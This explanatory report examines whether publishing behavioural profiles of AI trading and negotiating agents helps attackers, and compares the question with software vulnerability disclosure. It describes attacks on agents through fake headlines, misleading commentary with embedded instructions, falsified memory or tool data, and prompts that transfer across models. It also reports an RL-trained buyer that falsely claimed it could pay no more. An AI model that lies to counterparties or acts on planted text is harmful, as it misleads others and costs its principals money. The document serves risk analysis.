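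Copying an early leader in the LLM crypto trading contest would have lost money. After two and a half days, Grok was up 31% and Claude 23.5%, while Qwen was up only 7%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reported that Grok, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 all finished with less than their original $10,000. GPT-5 lost 63%. ForkLog reported that Qwen won.

Copying these trades in reverse would not necessarily have made money, because fees account for part of a trader's losses. Nof1 found that trading costs dominated the results in its early test runs. Suppose a model loses 10% of its money, 4 points on bad bets and 6 on fees. Someone who takes the opposite side gains the 4 points, pays the same 6 in fees, and ends up down 2%. Reversing GPT-5's trades might still have been profitable, given the size of its loss, but anyone doing so would have been betting that its forecasts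 would stay poor.

Predatory trading would have been harder still. When Claude opened its Bitcoin position, traders on Hyperliquid held open contracts on about 25,459 Bitcoin, roughly 41,000 times Claude's 0.62. Pushing the price of Bitcoin down by 1.5% to trigger the stop would have cost an adversary far more than the trade was worth. Claude stood to lose only about $1,000, and the adversary would have had to share that with everyone else betting on a fall. Predatory trading needs an illiquid market, and Nof1 had chosen six popular coins that were easy to trade.

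Nof1 wrote that the models faced "real counterparties trying to outsmart them", but it did not describe anyone profiting from the published positions, and neither did Empire, Blockhead or Protos. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody tried, because a trade against a published stop looks like any other trade. But any gains were probably minor, because the accounts were small and the markets were large.

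A small account is more exposed in an illiquid market. An option is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a certain date, and trading in a single stock's options is split across many prices and dates. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) points out that an agent's order may be the only visible one for a particular contract. If an agent with fixed rules accounts for most of the trading in that contract, a counterparty can infer the rules from public trade reports and wait to fill the agent's next order at a bad price. The counterparty wouldn't need a profile to do this, although a profile could indicate what kind of rules to look for. The paper describes this as a possible attack and does not measure how much it would earn.

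Publishing positions live is riskier than publishing the same trades after they have closed. Closing an open position takes another order, so a live record reveals a future trade, while a record of closed trades shows only the agent's habits. Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote a 1990 report that market makers in London preferred to delay disclosing large transactions so they could reduce their exposure before others took advantage.

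Secrecy about profitable agents may also make the public records unrepresentative. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk, quoted by ThinkAdvisor, expects people to keep quiet once their trading agents start working. The agents whose disclosure would be most damaging to their owners are therefore probably the least likely to appear in a public contest.

### When many accounts trade alike

Ten thousand accounts with Claude's Bitcoin position would have held 6,200 Bitcoin in total. That is about a quarter of the open Bitcoin contracts in Nof1's example, and more than the exchange's average four-hour trading volume. If they all had the same stop price, pushing the market down to it could have been worth the cost.

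Copy trading is one way that accounts come to make the same trades. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the crypto exchange Binance, said during Alpha Arena that strategies work best when nobody else has them, and that many people following the same AI strategy could move the market. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes bots that already profit from copiers in the extremely illiquid markets for joke cryptocurrencies. The bots buy ahead of the copiers, hide their own positions and fake enthusiasm for a coin, so the copiers lose money even if the trader they follow does not.

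Agents that run on the same model, or on similar ones, could also line up without copying each other. For *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily Buy and Sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, it was a unanimous Buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. The correlation ρ between their errors was 0.96. Zhang converts this into an effective number of independent voters:

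n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ) = 3 / 2.92 ≈ 1.03

Asking three models therefore added little to asking one. The high error correlation follows almost directly from the models' agreement, since three Buy calls on one stock are either all right or all wrong. The models also agreed less than it appears, because Zhang did not count Hold as a call. Overall, 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls were Sells, so most of those Sells must have come on days when at least one other model made no call.

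Only 1.8% of Claude's calls were Sells, which fits its pattern of rarely going short in Alpha Arena. This tendency has appeared in both cryptocurrencies and stocks. But trading ahead of a model requires knowing when it will buy and how much, not just that it tends to buy.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured similarity in a more controlled way. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade that simply responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. They then compared what was left, such as reactions to recent trends or analysts' opinions. If these leftover reactions have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N agents is

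(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. In their data, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. More capable models were more alike, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. An adversary may therefore be able to test one capable model and expect others to lean the same way, without identifying the model behind each account.

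Agents that trade alike can also make a market's prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated trading in an asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. With all three models, the price stayed closer to the true value as the number of agents grew. The agents had accurate information about that value, so by trading alike they pushed the price towards it.

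In another simulation, a shared tendency made a crash worse without any attacker. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) measured how three recent models trade and then filled a simulated market with agents that behave the same way. With 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall, a crash the size of the one that hit US markets in May 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%.

A published profile could help a predator in such a market. Someone who knew that a popular model sells when prices fall could short the stock at the first sign of trouble and buy it back after the agents had sold, much like the predator who earns $50 in the earlier example. The simulation measured how far the price fell, not how much anyone could profit from the crash. It also used hundreds of agents with the same habit, all trading the same stock. Robinhood had more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts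 by September 2026, but their owners can choose different models, stocks and instructions.

In the simulation, enforcing loss limits outside the model and having a way to freeze orders without waiting for the model to respond removed the extra fall. None of the seven academic trading systems with public code enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. But a limit that sells automatically creates another predictable sale, so a deployer has good reason to keep its exact level private.

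### Attacks on an agent's information

An attacker who controls what an agent reads can influence its trades without having to predict them. All three models that Wang and Saxena tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, sold their whole position after a single fake headline. In the simulated market, the headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents, because each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived at nearly the same time. The automatic pause that US exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of the 300 headline runs.

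The models also sold in response to a real hoax from 2000, in which a fake press release fooled human traders and cut the value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models reacted in the same way despite coming from different developers, so an attacker would have gained nothing from a profile that distinguished them.

Misleading commentary also reversed the benefit Ross and colleagues had found. They gave every agent eight comments per round saying that the asset's stated value was 25% to 30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower estimate. When all the traders were language models, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders. The comments included an instruction, so the experiment tested the agents' obedience as well as their judgement.

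An attack can do less damage when the agent follows a fixed procedure. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed a month of US stock prices to trading agents that started with $5,000. An agent that chose its own research steps earned 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with fake news mixed in. An agent that always followed the same steps earned 5.83% with the fake news, and its largest drop from a peak was 0.99%, compared with 4.92% for the first agent. The study also covered attacks that falsified an agent's memory, its account balance or the data its tools returned. None of these attacks requires knowing how the model usually trades.

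Options trading gives this kind of attacker more opportunities. In one of Wang and Saxena's examples, an agent sells an option that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and buys another that lets it sell them at $95 each. It receives $1 per share for the pair, so the most it can lose is $400 (100 × (5 − 1)). If a planted article convinces the agent that the second option is a waste of money, and it sells only the first, it can lose $9,900 (100 × (100 − 1)). A check that looks only at whether the agent is betting on a rise or a fall would miss the problem, because the agent's view of the stock has not changed.

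Wang and Saxena examined 26 options-trading systems. Of these, 17 could place trades without human approval, and none verified the source of the text it read. A profile could help an attacker choose a target, for instance by showing which models act on a single unconfirmed report. Withholding the profile would do little to protect these systems, because an attacker could still publish a fake story and wait for agents to read it.

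## How much a published profile adds to an attacker's own testing

An attacker who has never read a profile of a model can still pay for access to the model and practise on it, or try tactics on live agents and record the results. Publishing a profile helps the attacker only if it adds to what this testing reveals. The experiment that comes closest to measuring that added benefit compares players who knew their opponent's strategy with players who did not.

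### Knowing an opponent's whole strategy

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated two-player betting games so that models could not rely on games from their training. In one experiment, three models wrote complete strategies for 20 of these games, as programs that fix a move for every situation. Other models then played against the programs, either with the opponent's program and a plain description of it in their instructions, or with no information about its strategy. The cards and the opponent were the same in both conditions.

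Full knowledge of the opponent's strategy raised a player's margin by 0.72 chips per game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). Margin is the player's winnings minus the opponent's, so winning 3 chips counts as 6. The gain was roughly as large as GPT-5.4's advantage over DeepSeek V3.1, a mid-table model, in the main tournament, which was about 0.78 chips.

Three models played under both conditions. Shadarevian and colleagues also scored efficiency for five games they could solve exactly, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible response to the program to 1 for the best.

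| Player | Gain from knowing the strategy (95% interval) | Efficiency without it | Efficiency with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.87 (0.27 to 1.53) | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 (−0.23 to 2.08) | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 (−0.55 to 1.53) | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The two stronger models came so close to the best response that the difference is sampling error, which can also push their scores above 1. Llama, the weakest model in the tournament, gained nothing measurable on the solved games. Information about an opponent helps little if a model can't work out how to use it, but an attacker can rent a stronger model.

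A full strategy gives an attacker far more than any profile does. Independent readers of the descriptions of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs correctly predicted the move in all 755 sampled situations. Nobody could predict moves that accurately from a statement that a model concedes in every round and usually closes in the fourth. The programs also never changed, whereas a deployer can quickly rewrite an agent's instructions. The 0.72 chips are therefore best read as a rough ceiling on what a profile could add in games like these. The players also had no memory of earlier deals, so the comparison leaves out whatever an attacker could learn by playing repeatedly.

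A single tendency can still matter a great deal in some situations. One of the games has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and its rules reveal who holds the queen. The other player can bluff with the jack, which works only if the holder of the queen folds. GPT-6 Astra followed the equilibrium strategy and bluffed, but Llama called with the queen every time, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. One published sentence about Llama's habit would have prevented these losses, and so would a few practice games.

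### Knowing what the other side wants

Knowing an opponent's preferences does not reliably help a negotiator. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including the price, warranty and delivery date. In some trials, one side received a ranked list of the other's top priorities. The researchers scored each side's result from 0, the point at which it would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

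When only the seller had the list, the seller's average result fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably is not. The share of negotiations that failed also rose, from 13% to 22%. When only the buyer had the list, neither side's result changed much.

In their reasoning, the sellers identified the buyers' priorities early and mostly correctly, but they used this knowledge to accommodate the buyers and asked for little in return. A seller that gave up its preferred car model or interior got nearly the same price as one that didn't. Making the agents name a concession and a demand before each offer did not fix this, and more negotiations failed.

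The final price followed the first price either side named much more closely than either side's priorities. Against such an agent, an extreme opening offer is probably more useful than research into the agent's priorities, and it requires no information about the agent.

Qwen3-235B is an older model, as is DeepSeek-R1, which Cosentino and colleagues used to repeat the experiments. Some newer models use what they know more aggressively. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in trading, price bargaining and auctions, varying how much they knew about each other's valuations. In the trading game, the researchers counted counteroffers that increased the proposer's gain but reduced the two agents' combined gain. In the markets that gave the second agent the most room for such counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 per negotiation when each side knew only how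 the other ranked the goods, and 1.50 when each knew the exact values. As a share of the maximum combined gain, the second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points, while the first agent's fell by more than 22.

The bargaining results suggest that the rules often matter more than the information. With only one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers who knew the buyer's exact value got 97% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer made it. With six messages, the corresponding shares were 75% and 33%. Both agents knew the exact values in these trials, which isn't quite the situation of an attacker with a profile. When only one agent had exact information, Erdogan and colleagues found that it could still end up with less than its uninformed opponent if it moved second.

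Exact information can also lead agents to ask for too much. In the auctions, sellers raised their asking prices and most models' buyers lowered their bids, so trades that would have benefited both sides failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, total gains fell from 95% of the maximum to 64%. An attacker who demands more because of a supposed advantage risks losing deals in the same way.

Both studies disclosed what an agent values. A behavioural profile might help an attacker more than these results suggest, because it describes what the agent does, and advice such as "wait until the fourth round" is easier to act on than a list of priorities.

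### When research pays for itself

A simple model shows which attackers a publication would bring in. Suppose an attacker expects N encounters with agents that use a certain model. It identifies the model correctly with probability q, gains g from tailoring its tactics when it is right, and loses l when it is wrong. Researching the model's weaknesses costs C. Tailoring pays when

N(qg − (1 − q)l) > C

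If, for illustration, q is 0.9, g is $2 and l is $1, each encounter is worth 0.9 × $2 − 0.1 × $1 = $1.70 on average. If the research costs $5,000, the attacker needs 2,942 encounters to make a profit. If a published profile cuts that cost to $500, the attacker needs only 295.

Publication therefore makes no difference to an attacker with 100 encounters, who would lose money either way. An attacker with 100,000 would have done the research itself, so publication saves it $4,500 but doesn't increase its victims' losses. The new harm comes from attackers with between 295 and 2,941 encounters, such as a mid-sized online shop, a dealer in used phones or a small group of fraudsters.

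The number of encounters matters only because it multiplies the gain. A supplier that could win an extra $50,000 in a single contract would also pay $5,000 for research. With these numbers, publication changes the decision only for attackers who expect to gain between $500 and $5,000 in total.

Very simple findings are an exception. If a company advertises which model its agent uses, and the model's profile contains a move that anyone can copy, an attacker needs only a few minutes of reading. Even someone selling one bike could then profit. This is the main reason to treat an exploit recipe differently from a ranking.

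The calculation so far assumes the profile is as accurate as the attacker's own research. It will usually be less accurate, because the attacker can test the deployed agent, while the profile describes the model in an evaluator's game and may be out of date. If the profile fits 70% of the time, the attacker is right in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of encounters, and each encounter is worth only $0.89.

| Encounters | Profit from own research | Profit from using the profile | What publication adds |
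|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −$4,830 | −$411 | Nothing |
| 1,000 | −$3,300 | $390 | $390 |
| 3,000 | $100 | $2,170 | $2,070 |
| 10,000 | $12,000 | $8,400 | Nothing |

With 10,000 encounters, the attacker does better by ignoring the profile and paying for its own research. The profile helps attackers most if they could only just afford the research themselves. The principals can lose more than the attacker earns. With 1,000 encounters, for example, the attacker takes $2 from each of 630 principals, or $1,260 in total, but keeps only $390 after its mistakes and costs.

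The loss from a wrong guess matters as much as the gain from a right one. However many encounters there are, tailoring can be profitable only if q is above l/(g + l). This threshold is one third when the gain is $2 and the loss is $1, and it is 62.5% in the earlier example of the agent that pays 72. An agent that walks away from extreme demands increases the loss from a wrong guess, which makes even an accurate profile less useful.

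### Learning without a profile

The research may cost much less than $5,000. In the browser study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, 14,700 visits by AI agents cost $2,890, or about 20 cents each. The automated search for profitable attacks by Wang and colleagues tried roughly 50 to 60 sets of instructions per target. Playing five games with each set would take about 300 games, which at 20 cents a game would cost $60 in model fees, not counting the work of setting up the search. If the whole project cost $1,000, attackers with 589 or more encounters would do the research without a published profile, and publication would add only attackers with 295 to 588 encounters.

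The one weakness of practising on a rented model is that the attacker doesn't have the deployer's private instructions, but the evaluator who wrote the profile didn't have them either. A seller with thousands of automated conversations a day can avoid this problem by experimenting on real customers' agents as part of its ordinary sales testing. Trying five tactics on 20 agents each takes 100 encounters, and if a bad tactic loses $1 per encounter, the experiment costs at most $100.

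A model can also learn about an opponent during a single long interaction. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model played repeated games against several fixed types of opponent. Early on, it sometimes misjudged an opponent that always cooperated, and cooperated as well. By rounds 11 to 20 it had identified the opponent and increasingly chose to defect. It identified tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, in only some games. A profile would save the attacker those early rounds, which matters most when the whole deal takes four or five rounds.

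A player doesn't always need to identify its opponent to play well. The same model had only 26% accuracy in recognising an opponent that moved at random, yet it chose the best move with a probability of 87%, because constant defection is a safe response when the opponent's type is unclear. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) makes the related point that a player can earn a high payoff just by repeating what has worked, without forming any correct belief about the opponent.

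Competitors in a tournament can build their own profiles from past games. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an entry in a competition where agents play bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games against a pool of humans and AI agents. Arnold built 11 artificial opponent types, several based on behaviour the agent had first met in live games. When a policy failed, Arnold replayed recent games to find the cause, added the opponent's behaviour to the test set and kept a fix only if it improved overall results.

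However, the agent's estimates of its opponents did little to improve its scores. When Arnold replaced them with fixed assumptions, the average score changed from 0.238 to 0.234 in bargaining and from −0.251 to −0.262 in negotiation, and both changes were within the noise. In persuasion, the score rose from 0.269 to 0.312. These tests used Arnold's own artificial opponents, so they may not show what the estimates contributed in live play.

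The estimates could mislead partly because a single offer is weak evidence about who made it. In one live game, an erratic opponent's demand led the agent to overestimate the opponent's patience and make a large concession. A published profile could give the attacker a better starting point than one strange offer.

The opponent's conduct within a game was a better guide. In the persuasion games, some sellers lied about the quality of their products. Over 102 live games, the agent received a good product 4.2% of the time when it gave a distrusted seller another chance, and 76.3% of the time when it bought from sellers it trusted. It could rarely reuse what it learned in later games, because the competition revealed opponents' identities in only about half of the games and the agent usually met each opponent once or twice. The entry finished 55th of 198, so it is modest evidence of what a skilled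 attacker could do with such records.

### Attacks that work on many models

An attacker does not need a profile, or even the model's name, to use a tactic that works on every model. For example, every model tested favored the first proposal in the simulated market, and every model tested panic-sold after a fake headline. Haggling skill also seems to carry over, at least partly, from one opponent to another.

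Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized Qwen model to buy products from another copy of the same model. The training rewarded the buyer for the share of the surplus it captured, gave it nothing for a failed deal and penalised it for exceeding its budget. In one negotiation, the product's list price was $70 and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56. The trained buyer opened at $10, went up to $25 and then $30, falsely claimed it could go no higher, and got the product for $30.

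The researchers then tested the trained buyer against GPT-5.4, a seller it had never encountered. The scores are average rewards, where 1 means the buyer captured the whole surplus.

| Buyer | Against the Qwen seller used in training | Against a GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen model | 0.766 | 0.408 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 0.182 |
| Untrained Qwen model | 0.013 | −0.274 |

GPT-5.4 was a tougher seller for every buyer. The trained model's lead over the GPT-5.4 buyer was 0.364 against the familiar seller and 0.226 against GPT-5.4, so about three fifths of it remained. But the trained model reached agreement less often, 75% of the time compared with 91% for the GPT-5.4 buyer. A buyer trained specifically against GPT-5.4 might do better still, and the difference between its result and 0.408 would be a good measure of how much knowing the model helps. Wang and colleagues optimised a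 separate attack for each target, so the gains they report could reflect general weaknesses, weaknesses of a particular model, or both.

Research on other kinds of attack suggests that attacks developed on one model often work on others, though unevenly. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), prompts designed to make one model misbehave kept half their success rate on average when used on other models. They transferred better from safer models to less safe ones than the reverse. Most of the models tested were older. In *Genesis* (2025), attack strategies learned on web agents running one model remained effective on nearly all the others. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested hidden instructions aimed at AI reviewers of scientific papers and found that some styles worked only on particular models while others worked on most.

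Instructions meant to help a model also transfer unevenly to other models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) describes prompts that researchers tuned to improve chess play, each for a single model. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13 improved the play of all seven other models. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest improvement in its own model but made five of the other seven play worse.

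An attacker who doesn't know which model they face can start with tactics that work on many models. A profile helps most when it describes a weakness that only one model has, particularly if the tactic that exploits it backfires on other models.

### Why near-equilibrium play leaves little to exploit

In some games, an agent can play so that an opponent gains nothing from knowing its strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy.

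The same holds in every finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy guarantees the agent at least what it would earn on average if both sides played equilibrium strategies, whatever the opponent does, so its exploitability is zero. The closer an agent comes to playing this way, the less an attacker can gain from a profile of it.

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their betting games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategies. The five strongest models broke even on average, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a move that lost it nothing in 99.1% of its decisions.

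A strategy can break even against an equilibrium player and still be exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against a random opponent but loses every time to one who has noticed the habit. The models have a mild form of this weakness because they don't randomise properly. When Shadarevian and colleagues repeated identical situations in which an equilibrium player would vary its move, the strongest models nearly always gave the same answer.

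An opponent gains little from exploiting this habit in these games. If a model played every other move at equilibrium, an opponent who knew its fixed choices could win an extra 0.13 chips per deal from the weakest models, 0.06 from the strongest group and 0.02 from GPT-6 Astra. The models also make other mistakes, so their full exploitability could be higher. The researchers could not solve the hardest games, where the models' abilities also differ most.

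This protection doesn't extend to bargaining, where both sides can lose by failing to agree. No strategy guarantees the buyer half of the surplus, because the seller can always refuse to trade. The outcome depends on which side can convince the other that it won't concede.

### When it helps to be known as firm

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, as long as the other side knows. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example, who values the item at 80, uses software that rejects any price above 60. If the seller doesn't know this, it may hold out for 72 and lose the sale. Making the limit public helps this buyer, because a seller who knows about it will ask for 60 at once, since that price still earns the seller 20.

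*Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) shows how a player can profit from truthfully announcing its own future moves. In the paper's simplest example, a cautious player chooses left or right, and then a second player picks one of two outcomes on that side. Left can give the cautious player 0 or 2, and right 1 or 3. The cautious player judges each side by its worst outcome, so it goes right, where it gets 3 and the second player gets 2.

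Now the second player commits in advance to picking the outcome worth 2 to the cautious player if that player goes left. The cautious player's worst outcome on the left rises from 0 to 2, so it goes left and gets 2 instead of 3, while the second player gets 3 instead of 2. In longer games where each player makes n two-way choices, Artemov and Prud'homme prove that n announcements are enough to reach any outcome that this method can reach. Their result assumes an opponent who prepares for the worst, and the method can fail even then. For example, the same announcement has no effect if the two left-hand outcomes swap places.

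Experiments with language models give some evidence that firmness helps a negotiator. When Liu and colleagues instructed the seller to refuse nearly every offer, their trained buyer's score fell to 0.117 and GPT-5.4's to about zero. In the deals the trained buyer closed, it got only 13% of the surplus, and the seller got the rest. But a buyer can also score low because there was no deal, and two firm agents may never agree.

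A profile can give an agent a reputation for firmness only if the agent really is firm. A model's habit of holding out is weak evidence of this, because a deployer can change the model's instructions and a determined opponent may find a way around them. A limit enforced by separate software is more credible. Publishing results for many models helps some users and hurts others, since opponents may make better offers to a model known for holding firm and tend to make worse ones to a model known for giving in.

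The buyer also has to be careful about which limit becomes public. Its true reservation value is 80, so it still gains 20 if the seller knows it has a cap of 60. If the seller learns that the buyer would go up to 80, the seller can ask for 80 and leave the buyer with no gain.

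## What software vulnerability disclosure offers and where the comparison fails

Security researchers face much the same choice as evaluators deciding whether to publish profiles. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can help its users by describing it, but the description also helps attackers. After decades of argument, the security field now has written rules and deadlines for disclosure, and some evidence about the effects of publication.

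### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordination

Under non-disclosure, the finder keeps the flaw secret, or tells only the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) and lets it decide whether to tell users. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, sometimes including working attack code, so that users can protect themselves and the vendor has to act. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public once it is fixed or a deadline passes.

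In 2000, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that passes reports between researchers and vendors, adopted a 45-day deadline for publishing vulnerabilities. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that this helped "the bad guys", who don't need 45 days. He also thought CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both those who wanted faster publication and those who wanted less of it.

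In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC explains why it doesn't keep unfixed flaws secret. Other people often find and publish the same flaws before the vendor has had a fair chance to fix them, and researchers who see no responsible way to get a flaw published may feel they have to release it themselves to make the vendor act.

### From report to publication

A coordinated case normally has five steps:

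1. The finder privately sends the vendor a description of the flaw and instructions for reproducing it. If the vendor doesn't respond, the finder can ask CERT/CC for help, although CERT/CC turns down some valid reports for lack of time or because the flaw is minor, as its *Overview of the Coordination Process* explains.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and tries to reproduce the flaw. On the team that handles reports about the programming language PHP, someone has to do this before the team gives a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*).
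3. The vendor prepares a fix. CERT/CC may meanwhile tell others who can contribute to the solution or who run critical infrastructure at risk.
4. A deadline runs from the first report, so that the vendor cannot postpone the fix forever.
5. The vendor releases the fix, and the vendor, finder or coordinator publishes an advisory. It usually includes a CVE number, which lets everyone refer to the same flaw.

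The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, last revised in 2018, covers the vendor's side of this process. Vendors should offer a public way to report flaws, acknowledge reports, keep the finder informed, coordinate with other affected vendors, and publish advisories on how users can remove the risk. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how the vendor investigates and repairs the flaw. Neither standard sets a fixed number of days, so finders and coordinators set the deadlines.

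### Shorter deadlines since 2025

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, allows 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. In July 2025, it also began announcing each report within about a week. The announcement names the vendor, product and deadline but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). It is mainly meant to tell companies that build on someone else's component, such as a chip driver, that a fix is coming. For example, the team's *Reporting Transparency* page lists a report to Apple about macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

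Project Zero changed its disclosure deadlines on 13 November 2026. It now publishes after 90 days whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw, and it will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days after a patch no longer protected anyone. The team also finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

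The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that shortening the deadline immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared that developers would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, or would stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. The team is therefore shortening the deadline in stages.

Anthropic is moving in the same direction with flaws it finds in other organisations' software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the normal deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, because different finders increasingly discover the same flaw. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before releasing full technical details. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of the security company VulnCheck allows much more time but no extensions.

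| Organisation | Normal deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | May publish sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Google's general disclosure policy applies |
| Anthropic | 90 days; 30 or 45 for flaws reported from 1 January 2027 | 7 days |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days |

### What publication does to fixes and attacks

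Whether publishing a flaw does more good than harm depends partly on whether attackers would have found it anyway. Eric Rescorla made this argument in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004). In a simplified version, publishing a flaw leads to damage D before users install the fix. If nobody publishes it and an attacker finds it, the attacker first does damage S in secret, and then the flaw becomes public and causes D as well. If r is the probability that an attacker finds it, publishing does less harm when

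r(S + D) > D, or r > D/(S + D)

If the secret attacks would do half as much damage as the public ones, r has to be above two thirds.

Publishing might still be worthwhile at a lower r if each discovery left noticeably fewer flaws for attackers to find. Rescorla looked for this effect in four operating systems, using a public database of flaws, and found no clear evidence that the rate of discovery was falling. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) followed the OpenBSD operating system for seven and a half years and did find a decline, so the effect may depend on the software.

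Estimates of r vary. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined a private collection of about 200 attack programs and estimated that within a year outsiders discover 5.7% of the flaws those programs use. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public records of more than 4,300 flaws and estimated 15% to 20%. Both estimates are far below two thirds, but they date from before AI models could find flaws. A flaw can also stay in use for many years, which gives attackers longer to find it.

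The evidence that publication speeds up fixes is stronger. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to see how long vendors took to release patches. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if undisclosed flaws each had a 1% chance of being patched each day, half would be patched after about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, half would be patched after about 27 days.

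Project Zero's early figures also look good, but they leave out flaws that were still open. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 flaws within 90 days, and 95% of the 73 that were both reported and fixed after 1 October 2014. The second group covers less than five months, so it could include few slow fixes.

Publication also affects attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded attacks on honeypots, decoy computers meant to attract attackers. Releasing a patch for a previously secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, while patching a flaw that was already public reduced them. The spike fits with attackers learning about the flaw from the patch.

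Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws published in full with flaws disclosed through a more limited channel. Attacks on the fully published flaws started earlier, spread faster and reached more targets, although the total number of attacks was about the same. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used data from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

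Keeping software vulnerabilities secret harms people, but publishing them attracts more attackers. Coordinated disclosure is meant to deliver a fix at about the same time as those extra attackers arrive. That timing is much harder to arrange for a model's bargaining habits.

### The PHP flaws: news that leaked before the fix

In October 2026, two related flaws in PHP, which runs on about 70% of websites, leaked when a fix was nearly ready. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a server without logging in.

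According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the developers had known about part of the problem since 2024, when one of them noticed the first signs. Nobody could show a working attack, and each possible repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so the work repeatedly stalled. The Foundation called the delay a structural failure.

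On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it two weeks later. Fixing the flaw became the top priority. Alexandre Daubois writes in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026) that a draft fix was ready for review on 25 September and that the final version changed 390 files.

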